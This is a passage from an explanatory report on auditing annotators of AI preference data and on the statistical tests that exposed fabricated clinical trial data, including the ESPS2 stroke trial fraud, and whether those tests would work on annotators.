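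They also proved that repeats give more information per item than expert checks whenever 1 − δ exceeds the average of 4(p − ½)(s − ½). With δ at 0.02, this holds for almost any dataset. With δ at 0.64, repeats give more information only if p and s are typically below 80% for the more popular answer. The comparison consists of theorems and calculations on existing datasets, and no annotators took part.

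Repeats do better in the theorem because it assumes that people differ from one another but seldom change their own answers. If each careful annotator instead had a 70% chance of picking answer A at every showing, an annotator's two choices would match each other 58% of the time, and each would match the expert's choice just as often. Repeats would then be cheaper than expert checks but no more informative.

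### Comparing several annotators

Raw agreement can look high by chance. If two annotators each click "safe" on a random 90% of items, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that corrects for chance with the formula in the table, is zero for these annotators. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, and chance agreement would be 50%, so their kappa would be about 0.45. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published agreement measures, many of them mathematically equivalent, and note that nobody has settled what a good score is.

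Kappa treats every colleague as an equally good standard. The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, estimates how reliable each annotator is without any known answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the calculation, which usually runs like this:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for instance by majority vote.
2. For each annotator, build an error table that shows how often they give each label when the true label is A, and how often when it is B.
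3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each possible true label.
4. Rebuild the tables with these probabilities as weights, and repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

In the third step, the probability that the true label is k is proportional to:

(share of items whose true label is k) × (the product, over all annotators, of the chance that each would give the label they gave if k were true)

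Suppose A and B are equally common, and one annotator who is right 90% of the time chooses A while two who are each right 60% of the time choose B. The odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or four to one. The model therefore gives A a probability of 80% and selects it, although most of the annotators chose B.

This multiplication is valid only if annotators make their errors independently. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) states this assumption when it applies the model to code comments. The assumption fails when annotators copy their answers from the same chatbot. Suppose that three of five annotators do this, that the chatbot is right 70% of the time, and that the other two annotators are right 85% of the time. The three copied labels always form the majority, so the model treats them as correct. It therefore estimates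 the copiers' accuracy at 100% and that of the two careful annotators at only 64%. The GitHub study anchored its calculation with 400 items labelled by people, which could reduce this risk if those people did the labelling themselves.

The model also assumes that each item has a true label. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies a similar method to preference data and explicitly assumes that every comparison has one true preference. If 30% of people honestly prefer the less popular answer, the method counts them as wrong. An extension called GLAD also estimates each item's difficulty, so a mismatch on a close pair counts less against the annotator, but GLAD still assumes that each item has a right answer.

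### Choosing and hiding gold questions

With gold questions, the auditor decides in advance which answer is acceptable. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives two criteria for choosing them. The answer should be nearly certain, because otherwise a careful annotator could also get it wrong. The question should also look like the rest of the work, so that annotators answer it with the same care.

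To find such questions, they have a reward model estimate the probability that people would prefer each answer. They pick the pairs for which this estimate is furthest from 50% and suggest that human experts review them. Among the most certain tenth of pairs, the reward model's choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they tried.

They tested the method on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person picked the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were gold questions. Half of the participants saw these two in their ordinary form, and the other half saw them with an added sentence giving the answer to select.

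| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: people who passed both | People who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary form | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who passed did better work on the other pairs. But with 45 people in each half and seven other pairs per person, the four-point difference between the gaps could easily be chance. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether gold questions identify people who guess on hard pairs. Two questions are also too few to judge an individual, since someone clicking at random would pass both a quarter of the time. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, that person would pass about 5% of the time.

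Annotators can learn to recognise gold questions, and one who does needs to be careful only on those. An added instruction identifies a gold question immediately, and an unusually obvious answer may too. The two criteria, certainty and typicality, therefore conflict in a dataset full of close calls, because its most certain pairs are not typical. Repetition is another clue. Suppose that 1,000 annotators each label 500 ordinary pairs, with two people on each pair, and 20 gold questions from a shared set of 50. Two annotators who compared notes would find, on average, about eight gold questions in common but less than one ordinary pair. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite earlier work on this kind of collusion and recommend having a few tens to a hundred gold questions.

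An annotator who uses a chatbot for everything doesn't need to spot the gold questions to pass them. This method selects pairs on which a model is most certain and usually agrees with people, so a chatbot will probably get them right too. If it is right 90% of the time, it will score at least eight out of ten in 93% of tests. This is an inference from the selection method, and nobody appears to have tested it with hidden gold questions in preference work.

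### Tying pay to the checks

Both 2025 papers also analyze how an annotator would respond if pay depended on the results of these checks. They use a principal-agent model, a standard economic tool for situations where an employer can't see how hard someone works. In the model, the annotator knows the pay rule, dislikes financial risk, and weighs expected pay against the effort of being careful.

Under a bonus scheme, the annotator receives base pay plus a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark. The annotator becomes more careful until the extra chance of winning the bonus is no longer worth the extra effort. More gold questions make the test more precise, so the annotator can safely aim just above the pass mark. A company that sets a low pass mark and adds more questions may therefore get less careful work.

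This behaviour limits the value of additional checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues measure how much worse the company does than it would under an ideal contract if it could observe effort directly. They prove that with n checks, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a bonus scheme, and to 1/n if pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed. Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the loss to about 42% of its earlier size with a bonus and to 25% with proportional pay. No pay rule can improve on the 1/n rate. Liu, Cai and colleagues extend the bonus result to a wider range of tests, including quality scores for written demonstrations. They add that proportional pay gives the company less direct control over how careful annotators will be.

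These results are theorems, supported by simulations. The Prolific experiment offered every participant the same bonus, worth half the base payment, for passing both gold questions. Because there was no comparison group without the offer, the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

### When people disagree with themselves

Inconsistent answers can come from careless annotators or from careful ones who have no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues rank answers by how much signal they carry. Non-attitudes, where the person has no preference, carry no signal. Constructed preferences carry a weak signal, and genuine preferences carry the strongest. Some answers reflect a confusing task rather than the person's view. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, interpret constructed preferences with caution, and fix confusing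 tasks.

The researchers looked for all of these in two public datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which the same person had scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs of a confusing task, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so the proportions don't describe PRISM as a whole. They judged the causes partly from the content of the exchanges and did not ask the annotators.

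In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts said the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues then split the PluriHarms annotators by how consistent they were. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators therefore flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts, because those who remained were stricter. Testing annotators for self-consistency can change what a model learns from a dataset, even though the test doesn't measure their views.

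Whether the change is an improvement depends on why the inconsistent group was more lenient. Careless ratings spread over the whole scale would average about 50 and pull down the scores of clearly harmful prompts, so removing them would help. But people with lenient views might also find more of the prompts to be close calls and be sincerely unsure how to rate them, and then the filter would remove a real point of view. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

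### Honest minority views

The main objection to these checks is that they penalize honest disagreement and reward conformity. Suppose that 70% of careful annotators prefer the friendlier of two answers and 30% prefer the blunter one. Someone who always prefers the blunter answer matches a randomly chosen colleague only 30% of the time, while someone who clicks at random matches 50%. A filter based on agreement would therefore remove the honest dissenter first. If pay also depended on agreement, the dissenter would earn more by guessing what other people prefer.

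*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) found that this happens in practice. The researchers tested three filters on two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers. In one, 123 people had rated 350 items for harmful language, and in the other, 207 crowdworkers had answered questions about their working lives. The first filter used average kappa. The second, CrowdTruth, scores agreement but allows for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is a statistical model that estimates how often each person gives the true answer instead of spamming.

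All three filters often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. They worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of annotators. When they removed more than about 5%, the average label moved away from the honest annotators' average. In the crowdworker survey, no filter classified people more accurately than removing nobody. That baseline is hard to beat because 81% of the respondents were honest, so removing nobody classifies 81% of them correctly.

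Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's. Someone who answers "no" to every question about harm can agree with the majority quite often. The spammers who stood out were less random than honest people, because they kept giving the same answer. This finding applies better to rating scales than to pairs of answers shown in shuffled order, where a person who always clicks on the left looks random.

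An auditor could answer the objection by using gold questions only where reasonable people agree. A dissenter could then pass every check and still express unusual views elsewhere. But a reward model learns mostly from majority opinion, so it may be very certain about pairs on which a minority has good reasons to differ. Before using a gold question, the auditor could try it on careful people with varied backgrounds and drop it if more than a few fail. The auditor will still learn little from gold questions about how someone handles contested pairs. Two of the annotation managers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed stressed that gold labels have to represent the concept the task is meant to measure, or they will systematically miss problems.

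Another approach is to check whether annotators give the same answer when they see a pair again. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that scores each annotator on self-agreement and agreement with others, with an adjustable weighting between the two. If all the weight is on self-agreement, someone with stable but unpopular tastes scores well, but someone who finds two answers equally good doesn't, because a forced choice between them is nearly random. An auditor can reduce this unfairness by letting annotators answer "about the same" and by repeating mainly the pairs on which they expressed a strong preference.

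Annotators can also review their own reasons. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labelled how two sentences relate to each other, explained each label, and later judged whether their own explanations made sense. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers dropped the labels that annotators had rejected on their own review. It rose to 0.69 when colleagues' verdicts counted as well, though this brings back some of the pressure to conform. Self-review lets people withdraw mistakes without giving up an unpopular view, but it takes much longer than simply choosing a label again.

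If most annotators contradict themselves or each other on the same kind of pair, the auditor should look for problems in the task before blaming the annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated all low agreement as annotator error and refused to pay large numbers of workers. Widespread disagreement more often comes from ambiguous instructions or from items that lack the information needed to answer, and replacing the annotators will not fix either problem.

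## How do statistical tests expose fabricated trial data?

Statistical tests expose fabricated trial data by comparing sites and finding those whose measurements vary too little or are related in unusual ways, or whose dates are unlikely. The tests do not need source records, so they can work even when someone has invented those too. But they do not prove fraud. In a stroke trial with one confirmed case of fraud, the tests ranked the fraudulent site second, behind a site that had unusual patients.

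### Why invented numbers look different

All sites in a trial follow the same protocol, so central statistical monitoring can look for sites whose data differ from the rest by more than chance and real differences between patients would explain. Venet, Doffagne and colleagues explain in *A statistical approach to central monitoring of data quality in clinical trials* (2012) that people are bad at producing random numbers and forget the natural constraints on data. It is much harder to invent hundreds of believable blood pressure readings than one, because together they must vary as much as real readings, rise and fall with other measurements, and be dated on days when the clinic was open.

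Venet and colleagues distinguish four kinds of data error, which tend to leave different traces:

| Cause | Likely trace |
|---|---|
| A badly calibrated or imprecise instrument | Values that are all too high or too low, or that vary too much |
| Carelessness | Many missing values, and copying errors that are hard to detect |
| Fabrication, such as filling a gap with a plausible value | Too little variation, odd relationships between measurements, repeated patterns |
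| Falsification with a goal, such as making a patient eligible | A distorted spread of values, or a treatment effect unlike that at other sites |

### Favoured digits and impossible dates

The last digit of a blood pressure reading has almost no medical meaning, so people who invent readings may not think about it. Suppose that a site reports 200 readings, of which 44 end in 0, 36 end in 5, and 15 end in each of the other eight digits. If all ten digits were equally likely, each would appear about 20 times. The chi-square statistic adds up the gaps:

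χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected = 51.6

If every final digit were equally likely, chance would produce a value this high less than once in ten million times. But honest nurses also round their readings. If 20% of readings at the other sites end in 0, 16% in 5 and 8% in each remaining digit, the statistic falls to 1.4 when the site is compared with them, which is unremarkable. It is therefore safer to compare a site's digits with those at other sites than with equal shares.

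First digits are less useful for detecting fabrication. Benford's law predicts that about 30% of the numbers in many datasets begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law* supports using the law to screen data, but warns that first-digit tests may make more errors when values span only three or four orders of magnitude. Blood pressures span a much narrower range, and nearly all adult systolic readings (the higher of the two numbers) begin with 1.

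Dates are simpler to check. Weekends make up two-sevenths of all days, so someone who invents 40 visit dates without looking at a calendar will put about 11 of them on a Saturday or Sunday. At a clinic that opens only on weekdays, even a few weekend dates need an explanation, though it may be a typing error.

### Too little variation

Real patients differ from each other, and each patient's readings also change from visit to visit. People who invent data tend to understate both kinds of variation. In this made-up example, each patient has four systolic readings:

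| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 142, 131, 150, 137 | 141, 143, 140, 144 |
| Patient 2 | 168, 155, 159, 174 | 147, 145, 148, 148 |
| Patient 3 | 121, 133, 118, 128 | 137, 139, 138, 138 |
| Average of all readings | 143 | 142 |
| Standard deviation within patients | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| Standard deviation between patients' averages | 19.7 | 4.5 |

A test on the averages would not detect a problem, but the variance within patients (the square of the standard deviation) is about 31 times as large at Site A as at Site B. If the true variance were the same at both sites, a ratio above ten would occur by chance only about once in a thousand comparisons.

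The same idea works for whole trials. *Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials* (Hujoel and Hujoel, 2026) reports that an unusual variance helped uncover major cases of misconduct that led to more than 200 retractions. The study tested whether a large difference in variance between a trial's treatment groups could serve as a warning sign.

Low variation can have innocent causes, such as a site with similar patients or staff who round measurements heavily. In one trial where nobody suspected fraud, 13 of the 22 patients at a site had a recorded blood pressure of exactly 120 over 80.

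### Measurements that do not fit together

Taller people tend to be heavier, and people with high systolic pressure tend to have high diastolic pressure, the lower number in a reading. Someone fabricating data may lose these relationships by inventing each column separately, or remember them and make them too strong. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of similar methods in psychology, makes the same point about measures that are usually correlated, such as depression and anxiety.

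In *Detection of Outlying Correlation Coefficients in Multicenter Clinical Trials*, Desmet, Venet and colleagues (2025) tested this on data from an earlier experiment, in which 34 medical faculty members each made up the heights and weights of 40 students. The faculty members knew the real averages, the spread and the correlation, which was 0.43 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Desmet and colleagues placed each invented dataset among 19 simulated honest sites and repeated the test 100 times with new simulations.

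A test of the correlation alone caught the fabrication in more than 90% of runs for half of the 34 invented sets. Adding tests of the averages and variances raised that to 31 sets. Fabrication would probably be harder to detect in real trials, because the 19 honest sites all came from one ideal distribution and had none of the differences found between real hospitals.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a patient is on several measurements at once, allowing for how they correlate. For two measurements with correlation ρ, where a and b are the patient's distances from the average in standard deviations, it is the square root of:

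D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.6. A patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a D² of 2.8, and about a quarter of patients would be at least that unusual. A patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average in height and 1.5 below in weight has a D² of 11.3, which only about 0.4% of patients would reach. A check that looked at each measurement separately would pass both patients, because neither height nor weight is strange by itself.

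A distance can also be too small. Someone inventing patients may place every value near the average to make them look normal, but few real people are near average on every measurement. Suppose a patient is 0.45 standard deviations from the average on each of ten unrelated measurements. About a third of patients are at least that close on any one measurement, but only about four in a thousand have a D² that small across all ten.

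In *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011) invented patients of this kind, and their program detected them. It missed several others, either because the data did not fit its assumptions or because a site had too few invented patients.

### Allowing for honest differences between sites

Hospitals serve different populations, so a site can differ from the others without any fault in its data. A simple test ignores this and will eventually flag almost every large site, because a large sample makes even a small difference statistically significant. Mixed-effects models avoid this by estimating how much honest sites normally differ. For an average, the comparison is:

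z = (site's average − overall average) / √(τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of patients at the site, σ is the standard deviation between patients, and τ is the standard deviation between the sites' true averages. Suppose the overall average blood pressure is 140, σ is 20, and a site with 400 patients averages 145. If τ is zero, the site is five standard errors above the overall average and looks very suspicious. If τ is 4, z is only 1.2, and more than one ordinary site in five would be at least that far from the average.

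Desmet, Venet and colleagues first developed a test of this kind for averages, and their 2025 paper applies the same principle to correlations. In one of their trials, the average correlation between systolic and diastolic pressure was 0.57, but at a site with 226 patients it was 0.82. After the usual transformation, this is 7.7 standard errors above the average if honest sites do not differ, but 2.8 if they differ as much as sites did in that trial. The model still flagged the site, although nobody suspected fraud there. Across four sets of measurements from trials with no known serious problems, it flagged between 4.9% and 8.5% of sites, roughly what chance would produce at a 5% threshold.

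### One score from hundreds of tests

Each test gives a site a p-value, the probability that an ordinary site would produce a result at least as extreme. Venet and colleagues recommend testing every variable in the database, not just those that seem important, which can produce hundreds of p-values per site. At a 5% threshold, 800 independent tests would give an ordinary site about 40 significant results by chance. The data inconsistency score combines a site's p-values in three steps.

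First, the software takes a weighted geometric mean of the site's p-values. Fronc and colleagues give the formula, in which p is the result of one test and w is its weight:

G = exp(sum of w × ln p / sum of w)

If three tests with equal weights give p-values of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.001, G is 0.022. Highly correlated tests get lower weights, because a strange set of blood pressures may produce several low p-values that are all one finding. If the last two tests in the example each count half, G rises to 0.047. Ignoring such correlations can be a serious mistake. *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials* (Proschan and Shaw, 2020) found that without information about the correlations, it is extremely difficult to prove that patients' starting characteristics are inconsistent with chance.

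The second step is to find out how unusual G is, since G is not itself a p-value. An ordinary site's p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the geometric mean of many such values is about 0.37. A G of 0.30 is only slightly lower, but it would be very rare across hundreds of independent tests. The software uses resampling to generate many artificial sets of results. The share of these sets with a geometric mean at least as low as G is the site's overall p-value, P.

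The third step puts P on a scale where higher numbers are more suspicious:

data inconsistency score = −log₁₀(P)

A P of 0.05 gives a score of 1.3, the usual threshold, and a P of 0.001 gives 3. In the example with three equally weighted tests, P would be about 0.0008 if the tests were independent, so the score would be 3.1.

### The fraud in the ESPS2 stroke trial

The second European Stroke Prevention Study (ESPS2) tested the drugs aspirin and dipyridamole in people who had recently had a stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. It ran from 1989 to 1995, with 7,040 patients at 60 sites in 13 countries. One site enrolled 438 patients, and the organisers suspected problems there early on. Venet and colleagues recount that intensive monitoring was inconclusive and that an outside audit "also failed to establish guilt or innocence".

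Blood samples confirmed the fabrication in June 1993. Their drug concentrations did not match the prescribed doses, and later tests indicated that all the site's samples were mixtures of blood from a few people. Most of the 438 patients were real people with the disease, but they had never received the trial drugs. The organisers excluded the site, and a court later convicted the investigator responsible.

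de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, used the old database to see whether modern software would have found the site. The analysts did not know which site was fraudulent or what had happened there. They ran 838 tests on each site, including 337 on missing data and reporting rates, 319 on categories and 167 on continuous measurements such as blood pressure. Only two tests looked at correlations and two at weekend visits.

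Five sites scored above 1.3, and the fraudulent one had the second-highest score, 4.14. Its pulse rates, blood pressures and many of its laboratory results varied too little, both between patients and from visit to visit. It had reported serious adverse events (harmful medical events during treatment) but no minor ones, and its patients seemed to take their pills with unusual regularity. The sponsor had also noticed the steady blood pressures and pill counts during its investigation, but had made no statistical finding about the laboratory results. The low variation in those results makes sense if the samples came from only a few people.

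The highest-scoring site had a score of 5.0 and 113 patients, who were older and sicker than patients elsewhere, which explained all the differences. The other three flagged sites scored only 1.46 to 1.55. With 60 sites and a 5% threshold, about three would exceed 1.3 by chance. A flag should therefore start a review by the trial's staff, as it does in the system that *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* describes.

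De Viron and colleagues then repeated the analysis on earlier versions of the database to see when the fraudulent site would have stood out:

| Share of the site's final data | Date | Patients enrolled at the site | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | November 1990 | 163 | 1.15 | 6 |
| 25% | May 1991 | 205 | 1.73 | 4 |
| 30% | September 1991 | 241 | 1.83 | 3 |
| 50% | February 1992 | 284 | 2.88 | 2 |
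| 75% | December 1992 | 391 | 4.27 | 2 |
| 100% | June 1995 | 438 | 4.14 | 2 |

The site first crossed the threshold with 25% of its data, 13 months before the organisers made their own detailed statistical assessment in June 1992. But it ranked only fourth then, with a score that could easily have arisen by chance among so many sites. The result became hard to dismiss by February 1992, so the real lead was about four months. The database had also been cleaned, and de Viron and colleagues acknowledge that the errors in a live trial might have hidden some of the signs.

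### How often other tests are right

Cragg and colleagues collected the best published results for several other methods. Pogue and colleagues scored each site on three measures and added up the scores. According to Fronc and colleagues, one of the signs Pogue's team looked for was repeated readings from the same patient that were too similar. Van den Bor and colleagues looked for the fraudulent site in the ESPS2 trial using only data from before treatment began. O'Kelly and Knepper's team each tested their methods on data that doctors had helped to fabricate.

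| Method | Data | Fabricating sites found | Honest sites wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pogue and colleagues | POISE, a trial with real fabrication | More than 80% at some cut-offs | Less than 20% at the same cut-offs |
| Pogue and colleagues | HOPE, a trial with no known fabrication | None to find | 2 of 180 |
| Van den Bor and colleagues | ESPS2 | The only one, every time in some set-ups | 2% in the best set-ups |
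| Knepper and colleagues | Simulated fabrication | 6 of 7 in the best scenario | 23 of 171 in the best scenario |
| O'Kelly | Simulated fabrication | 1 of 3 | 1 of 19 |

These figures are encouraging but rest on very few fraudulent sites. Van den Bor and colleagues had only one fraudulent site to detect, so their results provide little evidence about other kinds of fraud. Knepper and colleagues' two figures come from different scenarios, so a single version of the test may not have achieved both. Kirkwood and Hackshaw described their results without giving detection rates.

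Most flags will be false alarms when fraud is rare. Suppose four of 200 sites fabricate data, and a test flags 86% of those sites and 13% of the honest ones. It will flag three or four fraudulent sites and about 25 honest ones. In the scenario where Knepper and colleagues had the highest share of correct flags, three of the 11 flagged sites contained fabricated data.

A study of the antibiotic moxifloxacin used such a test to choose which sites to investigate. *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia* (Kuzman, Bezlepko and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team scored 253 sites on signs such as enrolling many patients on one day, reporting few side effects or having very similar laboratory values. Staff then telephoned the 14 sites with the highest scores. Ten gave plausible answers and had records available for review. Two refused to be interviewed and two could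 not dispel the suspicion, for instance because patient files were missing. The team excluded all four sites and their 135 patients, although nobody proved fraud there. Because the team did not interview low-scoring sites, the study cannot show how many bad sites the score missed.

### Where the tests fail

Fabrication is hard to detect at small sites. In one of the trials that Desmet and colleagues analysed, the typical site had only eight patients. The average correlation between systolic and diastolic blood pressure was 0.56, but a site of that size would pass the test with any correlation between about −0.34 and 0.93. De Viron and colleagues advise using their method only in trials with at least five sites, and it also needs enough data from each site.

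The tests are also weak on answers that fall into categories, such as yes or no. For *Detection of atypical data in multicenter clinical trials using unsupervised statistical monitoring*, Trotta, Kabeya and colleagues (2019) altered data from a Japanese stomach cancer trial and had analysts search for the affected sites without knowing which they were. In every scenario, the methods cleared more than 93% of unaffected sites. But *Harnessing CSM to Drive Risk-Based Quality Management* (Trotta, 2020) reports that none of the methods could detect changes to a single categorical variable, however many patients or sites were affected. Changes to one continuous variable were detectable if they affected most patients at a single site. This matters for auditing annotators because a choice between two answers is categorical.

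Missing minor adverse events were an important clue in ESPS2, but a standard model for yes-or-no data can break down when a site reports no events. Fneish, Ellenberger and colleagues (2023) explain in *Application of Statistical Methods for Central Statistical Monitoring* that the estimated uncertainty then becomes enormous, so an unusual site can look acceptable. They examined two corrections that keep the estimates finite.

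Comparing sites also fails when too many share the same fault. De Viron and colleagues warn that the method may miss a problem that affects more than 20% of the data, such as a common misunderstanding of the protocol. *Bayesian central statistical monitoring using finite mixture models in multicenter clinical trials* (Hatayama and Yasui, 2020) shows why, using an example with five patients per site in which 20% of sites report values one standard deviation too high. If the monitor knew the distribution of averages at sound sites and flagged any site in the top 5% of that distribution, the test would catch about 72% of faulty sites. But the faulty sites raise the overall average and widen the spread, so a cut-off based on all the data catches only about 51%. Hatayama and Yasui propose estimating separate groups of sites and treating the largest as normal, which helps only if most sites are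 sound.

Statistical tests may also miss skilled fabrication. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that invented patient data can be statistically plausible and trigger no automatic flags. Nobody knows how many people fabricate data well enough to escape detection.

Much of the evidence for the data inconsistency score comes from people with a financial interest in it. Five of the seven researchers who reanalysed ESPS2 worked for CluePoints, which sells the software, and company employees took part in the 2019 simulations and the 2025 work on correlations. Keeping analysts unaware of which data were fabricated protects against hindsight, but it doesn't prevent them from publishing only the successes. Outsiders have few opportunities to test the score because sponsors rarely publish confirmed cases of fraud.

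## Would the same tests work on annotators?

Statistical tests from clinical trials could probably expose annotators who follow a crude rule, such as always picking the first answer, but would often miss people who take shortcuts only some of the time. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from running a full set of these tests on the annotators behind a preference dataset. Researchers have studied single tests, mostly on website users or on people who compared photographs. The rest of the argument is inference from how annotation works.

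### What each test would look for

| Sign in a trial | Counterpart in annotation | What it might expose | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured last digits | How often a person picks the first answer when the software shuffles the order | Clicking on one side | A mild lean that many people share |
| Too little variation | The spread of a person's ratings | Giving nearly everything the same rating | Avoiding the ends of the scale |
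| Measurements that don't fit together | The correlation between time spent and text length | Choosing without reading | Long breaks |
| Copied patients | Near-duplicate written reasons | Pasted text | The same fault in many answers |
| Impossible visit dates | The times when tasks start and end | A script, or several people on one account | Night work or a deadline |

Ratings can show too little variation, just as blood pressures can. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The combined ratings had a standard deviation of 1.72. An annotator who rated every pair −1 or 1 ("slightly better") would have a standard deviation of about 1, and a difference that large would almost never arise by chance over a few hundred pairs. But some careful annotators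 avoid strong ratings, so a narrow spread is only a reason to look further.

People who read both answers should usually take longer over long ones. Suppose the correlation between time and length is 0.5 across all annotators, but 0.05 for one person over 200 tasks. If all honest annotators have the same true correlation, that person is seven standard errors below the others after Fisher's transformation. If honest annotators differ by a standard deviation of 0.15 on the transformed scale, the gap is about three standard errors, with that variation included. A correlation close to 1 would also be odd, since a script that waits one second for every ten words would produce it.

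The auditor should compare an annotator's rate of near-duplicate reasons with that of other annotators on similar tasks. An annotator who writes 500 reasons creates 124,750 possible pairs, so some will be nearly identical by chance. A reason such as "The second response ignores the word limit" may also be the right one twenty times.

Tests of visit dates carry over least well, because annotators, unlike clinics, may work at any hour. Work times are useful only when they show a pattern that one person could hardly produce, such as 30 hours of work without a break. A sharp change in speed and accuracy at the same hour every day might mean that a second person takes over the account then.

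### An annotator who prefers the first answer

Suppose an annotator judges 500 pairs in shuffled order and picks the first answer 300 times. Without position bias, the expected count is 250, with a standard deviation of √(500 × ½ × ½), or 11.2. The annotator's count is 50/11.2, or about 4.5, standard deviations above that. If the auditor tests 1,000 annotators and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, the threshold is about 4.1 standard deviations, which this annotator exceeds.

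But this calculation assumes that honest annotators have no position bias, and the real panel may have some. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6% of tasks and the first won 36.5%, so the second won about 53% of the tasks that were not ties. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may favour what they read last, but warn that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, in which case the gap may not be evidence of annotator bias.

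If a panel leaned towards the second answer by that much, the annotator with 300 first choices would be even more unusual, with a z of 5.9. If it leaned towards the first answer by the same amount, z would fall to 3.0. Two or three in every 1,000 ordinary annotators would be at least that far from the average, so the result would no longer pass the stricter threshold.

People also differ from one another, as sound trial sites do. *Use of the Beta-Binomial Model for Central Statistical Monitoring*, by Desmet, Venet and colleagues (2016), allows for this when the data are yes-or-no events. The method fits one distribution to all sites and flags those that are unlikely under it. For an annotator who picks the first answer x times in n pairs, an approximate version is:

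z = (x − nμ) / √(nμ(1 − μ)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Here μ is the panel's average share of first choices and ρ measures how much people's true shares vary. With μ at 50%, the example gives:

| ρ | Standard deviation of people's true shares | z for 300 in 500 | Ordinary annotators at least this far from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 4.5 | 1 in 129,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.6 points | 3.7 | 1 in 3,800 |
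| 0.01 | 5 points | 1.8 | 1 in 15 |
| 0.05 | 11 points | 0.9 | 3 in 8 |

Desmet and colleagues report that ρ is typically between 0.01 and 0.05 in trials. It may be lower for annotators, because some of the variation in trials comes from differences between patients, so an auditor would have to estimate ρ from the panel. If ρ is 0.01, more data will not settle whether an annotator who picks the first answer 60% of the time is unusual, because even after a million pairs that annotator is only two standard deviations from the average.

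An annotator can be statistically ordinary and still produce poor labels. Someone who judges four-fifths of the pairs and picks the first answer on the rest will also pick the first answer 60% of the time overall. If the order of the answers is shuffled, this does as much harm as choosing at random on a fifth of the pairs.

A more direct check is to show annotators some pairs again with the answers swapped. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of how people and language models judge multilingual answers, did this with a random 10% of comparisons. The human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average, so answer order determined few of them.

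### The random clicker

An annotator who clicks at random will pick the first answer in about 250 of 500 pairs and pass the position test, but checking their agreement with other annotators will expose them. In the next table, careful annotators agree with each other 72.6% of the time, as InstructGPT's contractors did, and prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs. The figures are expected counts for 500 pairs, each also judged by one careful colleague.

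| Annotator | Picks the first answer | Matches the colleague | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful throughout | 250 | 363 | 300 |
| Takes the first answer on a fifth of pairs | 300 | 340 | 290 |
| Clicks at random | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 250 | 300 | 500 |

The random clicker's agreement is about 11 standard errors below a careful annotator's, or 4.6 if careful annotators' true agreement rates vary with a ρ of 0.01. Even 4.6 is above the threshold for 1,000 annotators. The annotator who sometimes takes the first answer is only 2.3 standard errors low on agreement, even before allowing for natural variation, so the position test is more useful for that annotator. Neither test would reveal that an annotator always picks the longer answer, so an auditor also needs to test for length.

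As with expert checks, agreement works less well on close pairs, and it can also single out an honest minority view.

The auditor needs every annotator's original labels to run these tests. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per task, kept the three most similar, and dropped tasks where even those three differed widely. Chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.84. Removing ratings that disagree will raise agreement whether or not those ratings were careless, and it removes the evidence an auditor would use to tell whether they were.

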